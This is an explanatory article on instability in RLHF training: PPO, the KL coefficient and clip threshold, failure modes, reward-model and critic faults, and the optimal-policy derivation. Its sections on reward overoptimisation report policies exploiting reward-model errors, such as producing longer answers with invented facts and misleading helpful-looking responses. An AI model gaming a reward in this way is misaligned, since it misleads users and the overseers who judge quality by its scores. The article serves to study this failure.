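# Instability in RLHF training: the KL coefficient, the PPO clip threshold, mode collapse and stagnation

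## The three training stages and the two limits on policy change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to specify but fairly easy to recognise, such as summarising an article or replying helpfully to a question. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with that network. During this last step, the model can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, stop improving, or break down altogether. Whether it does depends heavily on two settings that limit how much the model can change, the KL coefficient β and the clip threshold ε.

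OpenAI developed the recipe over about three years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and adopted the penalty that β controls from earlier work on dialogue agents. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. The summarization models were trained with 60,000 and mostly copied whole sentences from the source. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) produced better summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT.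 The paper includes nearly all the training settings, which makes the run a convenient worked example.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a hired labeller writes a response to each prompt, and the pretrained model trains to predict that response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A prompt like those in the InstructGPT data might ask for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in this stage. One copy of the fine-tuned model then becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, which researchers use to measure how far the policy has drifted.

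For the second stage the fine-tuned model generates several bear stories and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model starts as a language model too, but its final layer returns a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. It trains by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

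where x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeller preferred, y_l the other one, r_θ the score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one item beats the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that the preferred response should win 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter: adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

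The third stage needs prompts but no further human labels. Its classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed it for simulated robots and video games. PPO repeats a short loop.

First, the current policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch, 512 responses in the InstructGPT run. During the update, the version that generated the batch is called the sampling policy. The reward model then scores each finished response. A separate calculation compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model and reduces the reward by a penalty for the difference.

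A single score for a whole story says little about which words earned it. PPO handles this with a critic, a network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the amount by which things turned out better than the critic expected. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 when the bear reaches the beach, and the rest of the story brings a reward of 1.4; the token at that point then has an advantage of about 0.5. In practice most implementations blend the observed reward with the critic's own later predictions, a method known as generalised advantage estimation:

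$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the reward at token t (the drift penalty, plus the reward model's score at the last token), V(s_t) is the critic's prediction from the text so far, and γ discounts later rewards. The InstructGPT run used γ = 1, which means no discount. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on actual rewards rather than the critic's predictions. At λ = 1 it uses the actual rewards to the end of the response, which makes it noisy. At λ = 0 it relies on the critic's next prediction, so the critic's errors carry over into the estimate.

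In the update step, PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, while the critic adjusts its predictions towards the rewards received. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64 and went through them once. Their run covered 256,000 responses, or 500 rounds.

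This arrangement keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason the method is hard to scale. Only the policy and the critic change during the third stage. The sampling policy need not be a fifth network, since the program can store the probabilities that policy gave to the tokens in the batch. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues gave it parameters separate from the policy's because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

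### The penalised objective

Across the whole third stage, the policy π trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

that is, the average reward over the prompts in the dataset 𝒟, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model π_ref. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler.) For a given prompt the divergence is

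$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much more probable the policy's responses are under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over many responses on a logarithmic scale. It is 0 when the two models behave identically, and it is never negative. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 10 nats means that the policy's responses are typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Over a response of 100 tokens, this makes each token roughly 10% more likely on average. The measure is also asymmetric. Because the samples come from the policy, it rises sharply when the policy produces text that the reference model would hardly ever produce, but only slightly when the policy stops producing some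 of the reference model's responses.

β converts nats into units of reward. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02, so 10 nats of drift cost 0.2 points of score. On the Bradley–Terry scale a gain of 0.2 points moves a response from even odds to about a 55% chance of winning a comparison. At that price a fairly small improvement in predicted preference already pays for a good deal of drift. For any fixed β and reward model the objective has an exact solution, a reweighted version of the reference model.

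Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model trained, where its scores mean something. It also works as an entropy bonus, deterring the policy from settling on a single kind of answer. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, given the text s so far. A policy that is certain of its next token has an entropy of 0 at that point; one that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has 0.69 nats. Ziegler and colleagues had a further use for the penalty in their style tasks. Their labellers judged style alone, and the pull towards the original model had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

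### Why β and ε are not interchangeable

Both settings restrain changes to the policy, but they measure change from different models. β sets the penalty for distance from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training, while ε applies to distance from the sampling policy, which the loop replaces after every batch.

The clip applies to the probability that the updated policy gives a sampled token, divided by the probability that the sampling policy gave it. With ε at 0.2, the value in the InstructGPT run, PPO stops rewarding further increases in a good token's probability once this ratio passes 1.2, and further decreases in a bad token's probability once it falls below 0.8. This limit is needed because the advantages in a batch describe the policy that generated it, and they become less reliable as the policy moves away. Schulman and colleagues observed that unrestrained, repeated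 optimisation on the same data often led to destructively large updates. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says the clip approximates a trust region, a zone around the current policy within which an update is safe, with much less computation than earlier methods.

The clip alone does not usefully limit how much a policy can change over a run, because each batch starts again from a ratio of 1 and permitted changes compound. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 1 in 1,000 at a certain point in a response, and each batch multiplies that probability by 1.2, which the clip permits. After 35 batches, the probability is about 59%. The InstructGPT run had 500 batches, and the runs of Ziegler and colleagues, at two million responses each, had roughly 2,000 to 4,000.

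β, for its part, gives no protection against a single bad step. The penalty enters through the reward and makes drift less profitable on average, but it does not bound the size of any one update, and an overly high learning rate or a badly wrong critic can still wreck a policy that was close to its reference a moment before.

Notation has probably added to the confusion. In most RLHF papers, β is the coefficient on drift from the reference model. The 2017 PPO paper also uses β for a KL penalty, but that penalty is an alternative to the clip and applies to distance from the sampling policy. Zheng and colleagues keep β for this older penalty and write η for the coefficient on drift from the supervised model.

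### Runs without a critic or a reward model

Since 2025 many training runs have kept this loop and replaced some of its parts. For mathematics and programming a verifiable reward can stand in for the reward model: an automatic check returns 1 if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, also removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes the advantage of each from the group's own scores:

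$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

Many of these runs also set β to 0, mainly because an automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model, and this lets them drop the reference model too. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists the GLM-5 and Kimi models among those whose recipes have no KL penalty. He adds that in long tasks with many rounds of tool use, drift from the sampling policy now causes more trouble than drift from the starting point. In practice, a recipe may limit one kind of drift without limiting the other.

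### Four ways a run can fail

Papers use the word "collapse" for several different things, so it helps to fix the terms.

- Reward overoptimisation: the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people judge it falls.
- Training collapse: the run breaks down suddenly, with falling reward or degenerate text, and does not recover.
- Mode collapse: the policy's outputs concentrate on few kinds of response, even if each one is good.
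- Stagnation: reward or quality stops improving although better responses are attainable.

The table shows how four measurements typically move in each failure and in a healthy run. A single run can show two of the failures at once.

| | Reward | KL from the reference model | Entropy | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy run | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off or wanders | Falls gradually | Rises |
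| Reward overoptimisation | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Usually falls | Rises at first, then falls |
| Training collapse | Drops suddenly | Usually jumps | Shoots up or drops to near 0 | Falls sharply |
| Mode collapse | Holds or rises | Rises, sometimes only modestly | Falls, often early | Single responses may stay good; variety shrinks |
| Stagnation | Flat | Stays low if β is too high; otherwise varies | Little change if β is too high; already low if the policy has stopped exploring | Flat |

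The overoptimisation row has direct evidence from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained policies at a range of β values and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with human preference. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in dialogue, which they called "pattern collapse". Reward and KL rose and responses grew longer, but human judges saw no matching improvement. There was also a fall in perplexity, a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its own text that tends to move with entropy. In the terms used here, this is reward overoptimisation with signs of mode collapse, but not training collapse, because the training loss converged smoothly throughout.

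Reward rises in both healthy and overoptimised runs, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. A flat reward curve may mean that the policy has reached the best responses it can produce, or that the KL penalty is preventing it from reaching them. Ouyang and colleagues found that setting β, the penalty's coefficient, too high significantly reduced the reward on held-out prompts.

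## Faults carried over from supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

The reference model, the reward model and the critic's starting values are all set before reinforcement learning begins. A fault in any of them can spoil a run at every reasonable value of β and ε.

Zheng and colleagues tested several of these starting points on models of 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, that had extra pretraining on Chinese text, using a million instruction examples for two epochs (passes through the data). Hired annotators compared 39,000 pairs of Chinese responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team trained one reward model on most of these pairs and a second, English one on 160,000 public comparisons. They then ran PPO on 28,000 prompts, sampling 128 responses per batch. Most of the experiments used a subset of the Chinese data and stopped once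 the trend was clear, so they are better evidence about stability than about final quality. The team named the most stable combination of choices PPO-max, and each experiment on initialisation changed one part of it.

### Starting without supervised fine-tuning

When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran PPO directly on the pretrained model, the policy lost much of its ability to model language, and its responses earned lower rewards than those of the fine-tuned model. They concluded that PPO needs to start from a competent dialogue model.

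Later runs show that this is not true of every model and reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) evaluated six models from the RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3, an open model family. These models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, with separate versions for areas such as mathematics and code, and they did not break down. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 94–97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, as did the pretrained model.

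The RL-Zero models were not much more reliable than the pretrained model, though. They solved between 49% and 61% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for an Olmo 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and two further stages. In story writing, which their training did not reward, they won only about half of their comparisons with the pretrained model. Direct reinforcement learning avoided damaging these models without turning them into the kind of assistant Zheng and colleagues were trying to build.

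The reward is probably the main reason for the different outcomes. The reward model of Zheng and colleagues had learned from comparisons between dialogue responses, so its scores for the output of a raw pretrained model had little basis. An automatic check of a mathematics answer is equally valid for clumsy and fluent text. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the two kinds of reward on a small puzzle task, with β at 0. With the true reward, PPO improved the policy throughout training. With a learned reward model, performance rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its baseline, as the policy moved to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Both policies had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the difference comes from the reward alone.

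The pretrained model matters too, because PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The Olmo model already produced at least one correct GSM8K answer in almost every group of 16. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified policy and a well-chosen reward model, the training time needed for a given improvement has an upper limit inversely proportional to the starting probability of a good response. If fine-tuning raises that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the limit falls by a factor of 100.

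Some recipes therefore keep supervised fine-tuning but use very few examples. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on dozens of examples before training it on competition mathematics. The examples taught it a format in which the reasoning comes before the answer.

### An overconfident reference model

Errors in the reference model's probabilities carry over into the KL penalty. If the reference model assigns almost no probability to a reasonable continuation, the policy receives a large penalty for sampling it.

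Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, worked out how this can destabilise training. They studied simulated robots and a simulated hand, not language models. An action in these tasks is a set of continuous numbers, and both policy and reference are normal distributions over actions. For one such number, with policy mean μ and variance σ², and reference mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the divergence is

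$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

A confident reference has a small variance σ₀², which is in the denominator. If the two means are 0.5 apart, the gap between them contributes 12.5 nats to the KL divergence at a reference variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient contains a term that also grows as 1/σ₀², so it has no upper limit as the reference approaches certainty.

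To test this, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean actions at about 60% of optimal quality and changed only its variance, between 0.001 and 0.01. With lower variance, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns collapsed or stayed low. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

Such references arise from ordinary training. Training a neural network to imitate demonstrations does not reward it for being uncertain about situations the demonstrations never reach. In these experiments its variance shrank towards zero there, so the reference was most confident where it had the least evidence. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. In a door-opening task, policies trained against a neural-network reference with a variance floor of about 0.01 succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. When the reference had the same mean actions but a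 variance that rose away from the demonstrations, the success rate reached nearly 100%.

The problem is milder for language models because they choose from a finite list of tokens and the penalty for a token depends on the logarithm of its probability. If the policy gives a token a probability of one half and the reference gives it one in a million, the penalty is about 13 nats. Lowering the reference's probability to one in a billion adds only about 7 more. Standard PPO also subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the gradient formula for continuous actions does not apply. Even so, 13 nats is a large penalty for one token. At InstructGPT's β, it lowers the reward by 0.26 points.

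Changing β does not fix a badly calibrated reference model, because β multiplies every token's penalty by the same factor. Lowering it enough to make the unjustified penalties tolerable weakens the justified ones equally. Overconfidence is a plausible fault in language models, since Karouzos and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the outputs of just two teacher models removed much of the variety in a model's outputs.

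### Reward-model errors become targets

A reward model's scores are most reliable for responses like those it trained on, but it makes systematic errors even on those. Zheng and colleagues examined the test pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with people. In the Chinese pairs, the higher-scoring response was notably longer than the one people preferred and usually contained invented facts. For a prompt asking who the gymnast Zou Kai was, a long answer with a false birth date and a made-up record scored well above a short, accurate one. The English reward model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to misleading ones that looked helpful.

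Reward model errors like these lower test accuracy only a little, but they have a larger effect in reinforcement learning because the policy samples many responses and PPO raises the probability of the ones that score best. If padding earns extra points, padded responses receive positive advantages batch after batch. Zheng and colleagues tried many ways of constraining PPO and saw the same early changes in response length and perplexity each time. They suggest that a bias in the reward model may be the cause.

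A stronger KL penalty slows this process but may not produce a useful policy. *(N,K)-Puzzle* reports that a strong penalty kept the policy from learning and a weak one let performance drop, and it judged KL regularisation ineffective with its learned reward model. The puzzle is a small, artificial task, so the result does not rule out an intermediate penalty that works well on other tasks.

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, but Zheng and colleagues found early evidence that this measure is not enough. Their reward models improved quickly for the first 200 training steps, about a fifth of an epoch, and by then were about as accurate as after a full epoch. Yet when they ran PPO from the 200-step checkpoint, they described the results as unsatisfactory. They give no score for these runs, and because they also initialized the critic from the reward model,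 the problem could come from the reward model's scores, the critic or both.

### Which reward-model properties predict success

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation of how an accurate reward model can train a policy badly. Accuracy depends only on the order in which the model ranks responses. Policy updates also depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the policy usually gives one of two answers to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, another 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second gives the policy almost no reason to change. Razin and colleagues measure this separation as reward variance:

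$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

The policy generates the responses y, so the same reward model can give high-variance rewards for one policy and low-variance rewards for another. It may separate good and bad responses clearly in general but give nearly equal scores to the few that a particular policy tends to produce.

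*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* (Razin et al., 2025) proves a lower bound on the time needed for any given rise in reward. The bound depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. It is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, averaged over the training prompts, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. The run would look stagnant, much as it would if the KL coefficient β were too high.

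For the experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated scores from ArmoRM, an existing high-quality reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgments. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from only comparisons between the starting policy's own responses to only comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Rewards were on a common scale, so a reward model could not have higher variance just because its scores were larger numbers.

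| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
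| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

In one experiment, a policy was trained with each of several reward models using RLOO, a method that, like GRPO, has no critic. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. The average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but gave them scores close together led to significantly slower improvement than less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

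The negative correlations need careful interpretation because they come from only a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but uninformative. The researchers also note that accuracy and reward gains are not always negatively related. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance makes a policy learn quickly, including from the reward model's mistakes. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

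Larger PPO runs also show that once a reward model is reasonably good, its benchmark ranking is a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scores reward models on 1,865 prompts, each with several candidate responses. It also reports PPO runs with 17 reward models, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, at a β of 0.05. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on the preference data.

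Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or had trained on different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not close the gap between reward models that shared the policy's starting model and those that didn't. But the same benchmark predicted success well when the task was only to pick the best of 16 finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models. That fits the account of Razin and colleagues, since picking the best response requires only a correct ranking.

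Some reward models write out a justification before giving a verdict, and the quality of that reasoning may help predict the quality of the trained policy. *R-Align* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for a score that also accounted for the reasoning. However, the verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely.

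Evidence on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is thinner. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models tend to score well on RewardBench 2, though the link is imperfect and benchmark scores are a weak guide to PPO results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a language-model judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. The better reward only partly improved the policy, because it gave almost no usable signal for some groups of sampled answers. Calibration seems to protect against false rewards, but it does not guarantee that rewards differ enough between answers for the policy to learn.

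### A badly initialised critic

Even when the reward is exactly right, the critic's prediction errors at the start of a run, while it is still undertrained, can distort the advantages and push the policy in arbitrary or systematically wrong directions.

Yuan and colleagues traced one such failure. They used an automatic check that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they set β to 0, as is common with such checks. With standard PPO, including the clip, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition, fell with them. The check graded only the final answer and was unlikely to favour short responses, so the cause had to lie in the advantages.

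Yuan and colleagues initialised their critic from a reward model, as is usual. A reward model is trained to score a response only at its last token, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens, where the response is less complete. A critic should instead predict, at every token, the reward that the finished response will earn. When the reward model is used as a critic, its predictions rise as the response proceeds, and generalised advantage estimation counts each rise towards a token's advantage. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end receives an advantage of about 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2, even if it did nothing to improve the answer. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had a larger positive bias, and they attribute the shrinking responses to this. The PPO clip limits each update but cannot remove this bias, which has the same direction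 in every batch.

To address this, they trained the critic before the policy. They froze the fine-tuned policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic to predict the actual final rewards. The critic's error fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved to the right scale, and then more slowly, as it learned which tokens tended to lead to correct answers. Continuing into the slower phase helped, up to a point. In one comparison, AIME scores rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of critic training to 30.1% with 100, but fell to 25.1% with 150.

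| Training method | AIME problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with critic pre-training | 29.4% |
| PPO with critic pre-training and separate λ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With a pre-trained critic, response length no longer collapsed. The second change in the table deals with an error that arises during training. At λ = 0.95, the signal from the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token it travels back, so a token 100 places from the end receives about 0.6% of it. The critic's targets early in a long solution then consist almost entirely of its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic so that the full reward reached every token, and kept it below 1 for the policy to limit noise. *VAPO* (2025), a later PPO recipe for long reasoning, adopted both changes.

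The effect was much smaller in dialogue. Zheng and colleagues compared a critic initialised from the reward model with one initialised from the supervised model with a random output layer. Both runs converged to similar results and differed only in numerical stability near the start. Pre-training the critic made training steadier, and they recommend it in place of the usual learning-rate warm-up, which keeps the first updates small. Response length may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Dialogue responses are usually far shorter than the reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' runs, where the limit was 8,000 tokens or more, so a critic's early errors build up over fewer tokens.

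## How the KL coefficient sets the optimal policy

For a given reference model and reward model, each value of β defines exactly one optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how steeply the factor grows.

### Deriving the formula

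The policy can respond differently to each prompt, so it is enough to work through one prompt, and x drops out of the notation. For that prompt the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where the sums run over every possible response y. Collecting everything under one sum and taking out a factor of −β gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \pi(y) - \log\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big)\right]$$

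The bracket compares π with the product of the reference probability and an exponential of the score. This product is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not generally add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The logarithm of the product is therefore log π*(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

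$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions match, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π = π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same problem as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives the proof in this form, and *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The proof requires β > 0 and a finite Z, and Z is finite for any bounded reward.

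The KL penalty uses the divergence from the policy to the reference model, which training software can estimate and plot. The divergence from the policy to π* is 0 at the optimum, but training logs don't include it because computing it requires Z, a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. They rearranged the formula to express the reward through the optimal policy:

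$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so log Z cancels when this expression replaces each score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can then fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Three responses at three values of β

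Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response has the lowest score. At β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.98, gives the optimal policy. The table shows the same calculation for two other values of β, with most cells rounded to two decimals.

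| | Response A (score 0) | Response B (score 1) | Response C (score 2) | Mean reward | KL from the reference model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.02 and a KL penalty of 0.34, for a net of 0.68. The reference policy has a net of 0.40. A policy that always gave response C would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30.

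As β grows, every exponential factor approaches 1 and the optimal policy approaches the reference model. As β approaches 0, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response. The KL divergence then levels off at 2.30 nats, the natural logarithm of 10, because response C has probability 0.1 under the reference model. If several responses share the top score, they split the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. A response with reference probability 0 stays at 0 for every β, because the exponential factor only multiplies the reference probability.

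For any two responses a and b, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to show what β trades off:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The reference model makes A seven times as likely as C, but C's reward is 2 points higher. The optimal policy makes them equally likely at β = 2 / log 7, or about 1.03, which is why C is only just ahead of A at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, one scoring 0.75 and the other, much rarer under the reference model, scoring 1. The predicted crossover was at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's more likely answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. When two responses have equal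 scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model whatever β is, which is one reason the optimal policy can lack diversity.

The formula becomes simpler still with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, the optimal policy's success rate is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

If the reference model solves a question 10% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Z also becomes much easier to estimate. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that averaging e^(r/β) over several answers sampled from the reference model is enough, though a small sample will usually miss the correct answers to a very hard question.

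### Comparing β between papers

Reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. Scores of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 2 give the same optimum as scores of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1. Doubling every reward is therefore equivalent to halving β. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation before training changes the effective penalty, even though β stays the same.

Adding a constant to every score does not change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels between the numerator and Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) shifted its reward model's scores so that human demonstrations averaged 0, as in the InstructGPT run. The shift made runs easier to compare and may have helped optimisation, but it did not change the optimum.

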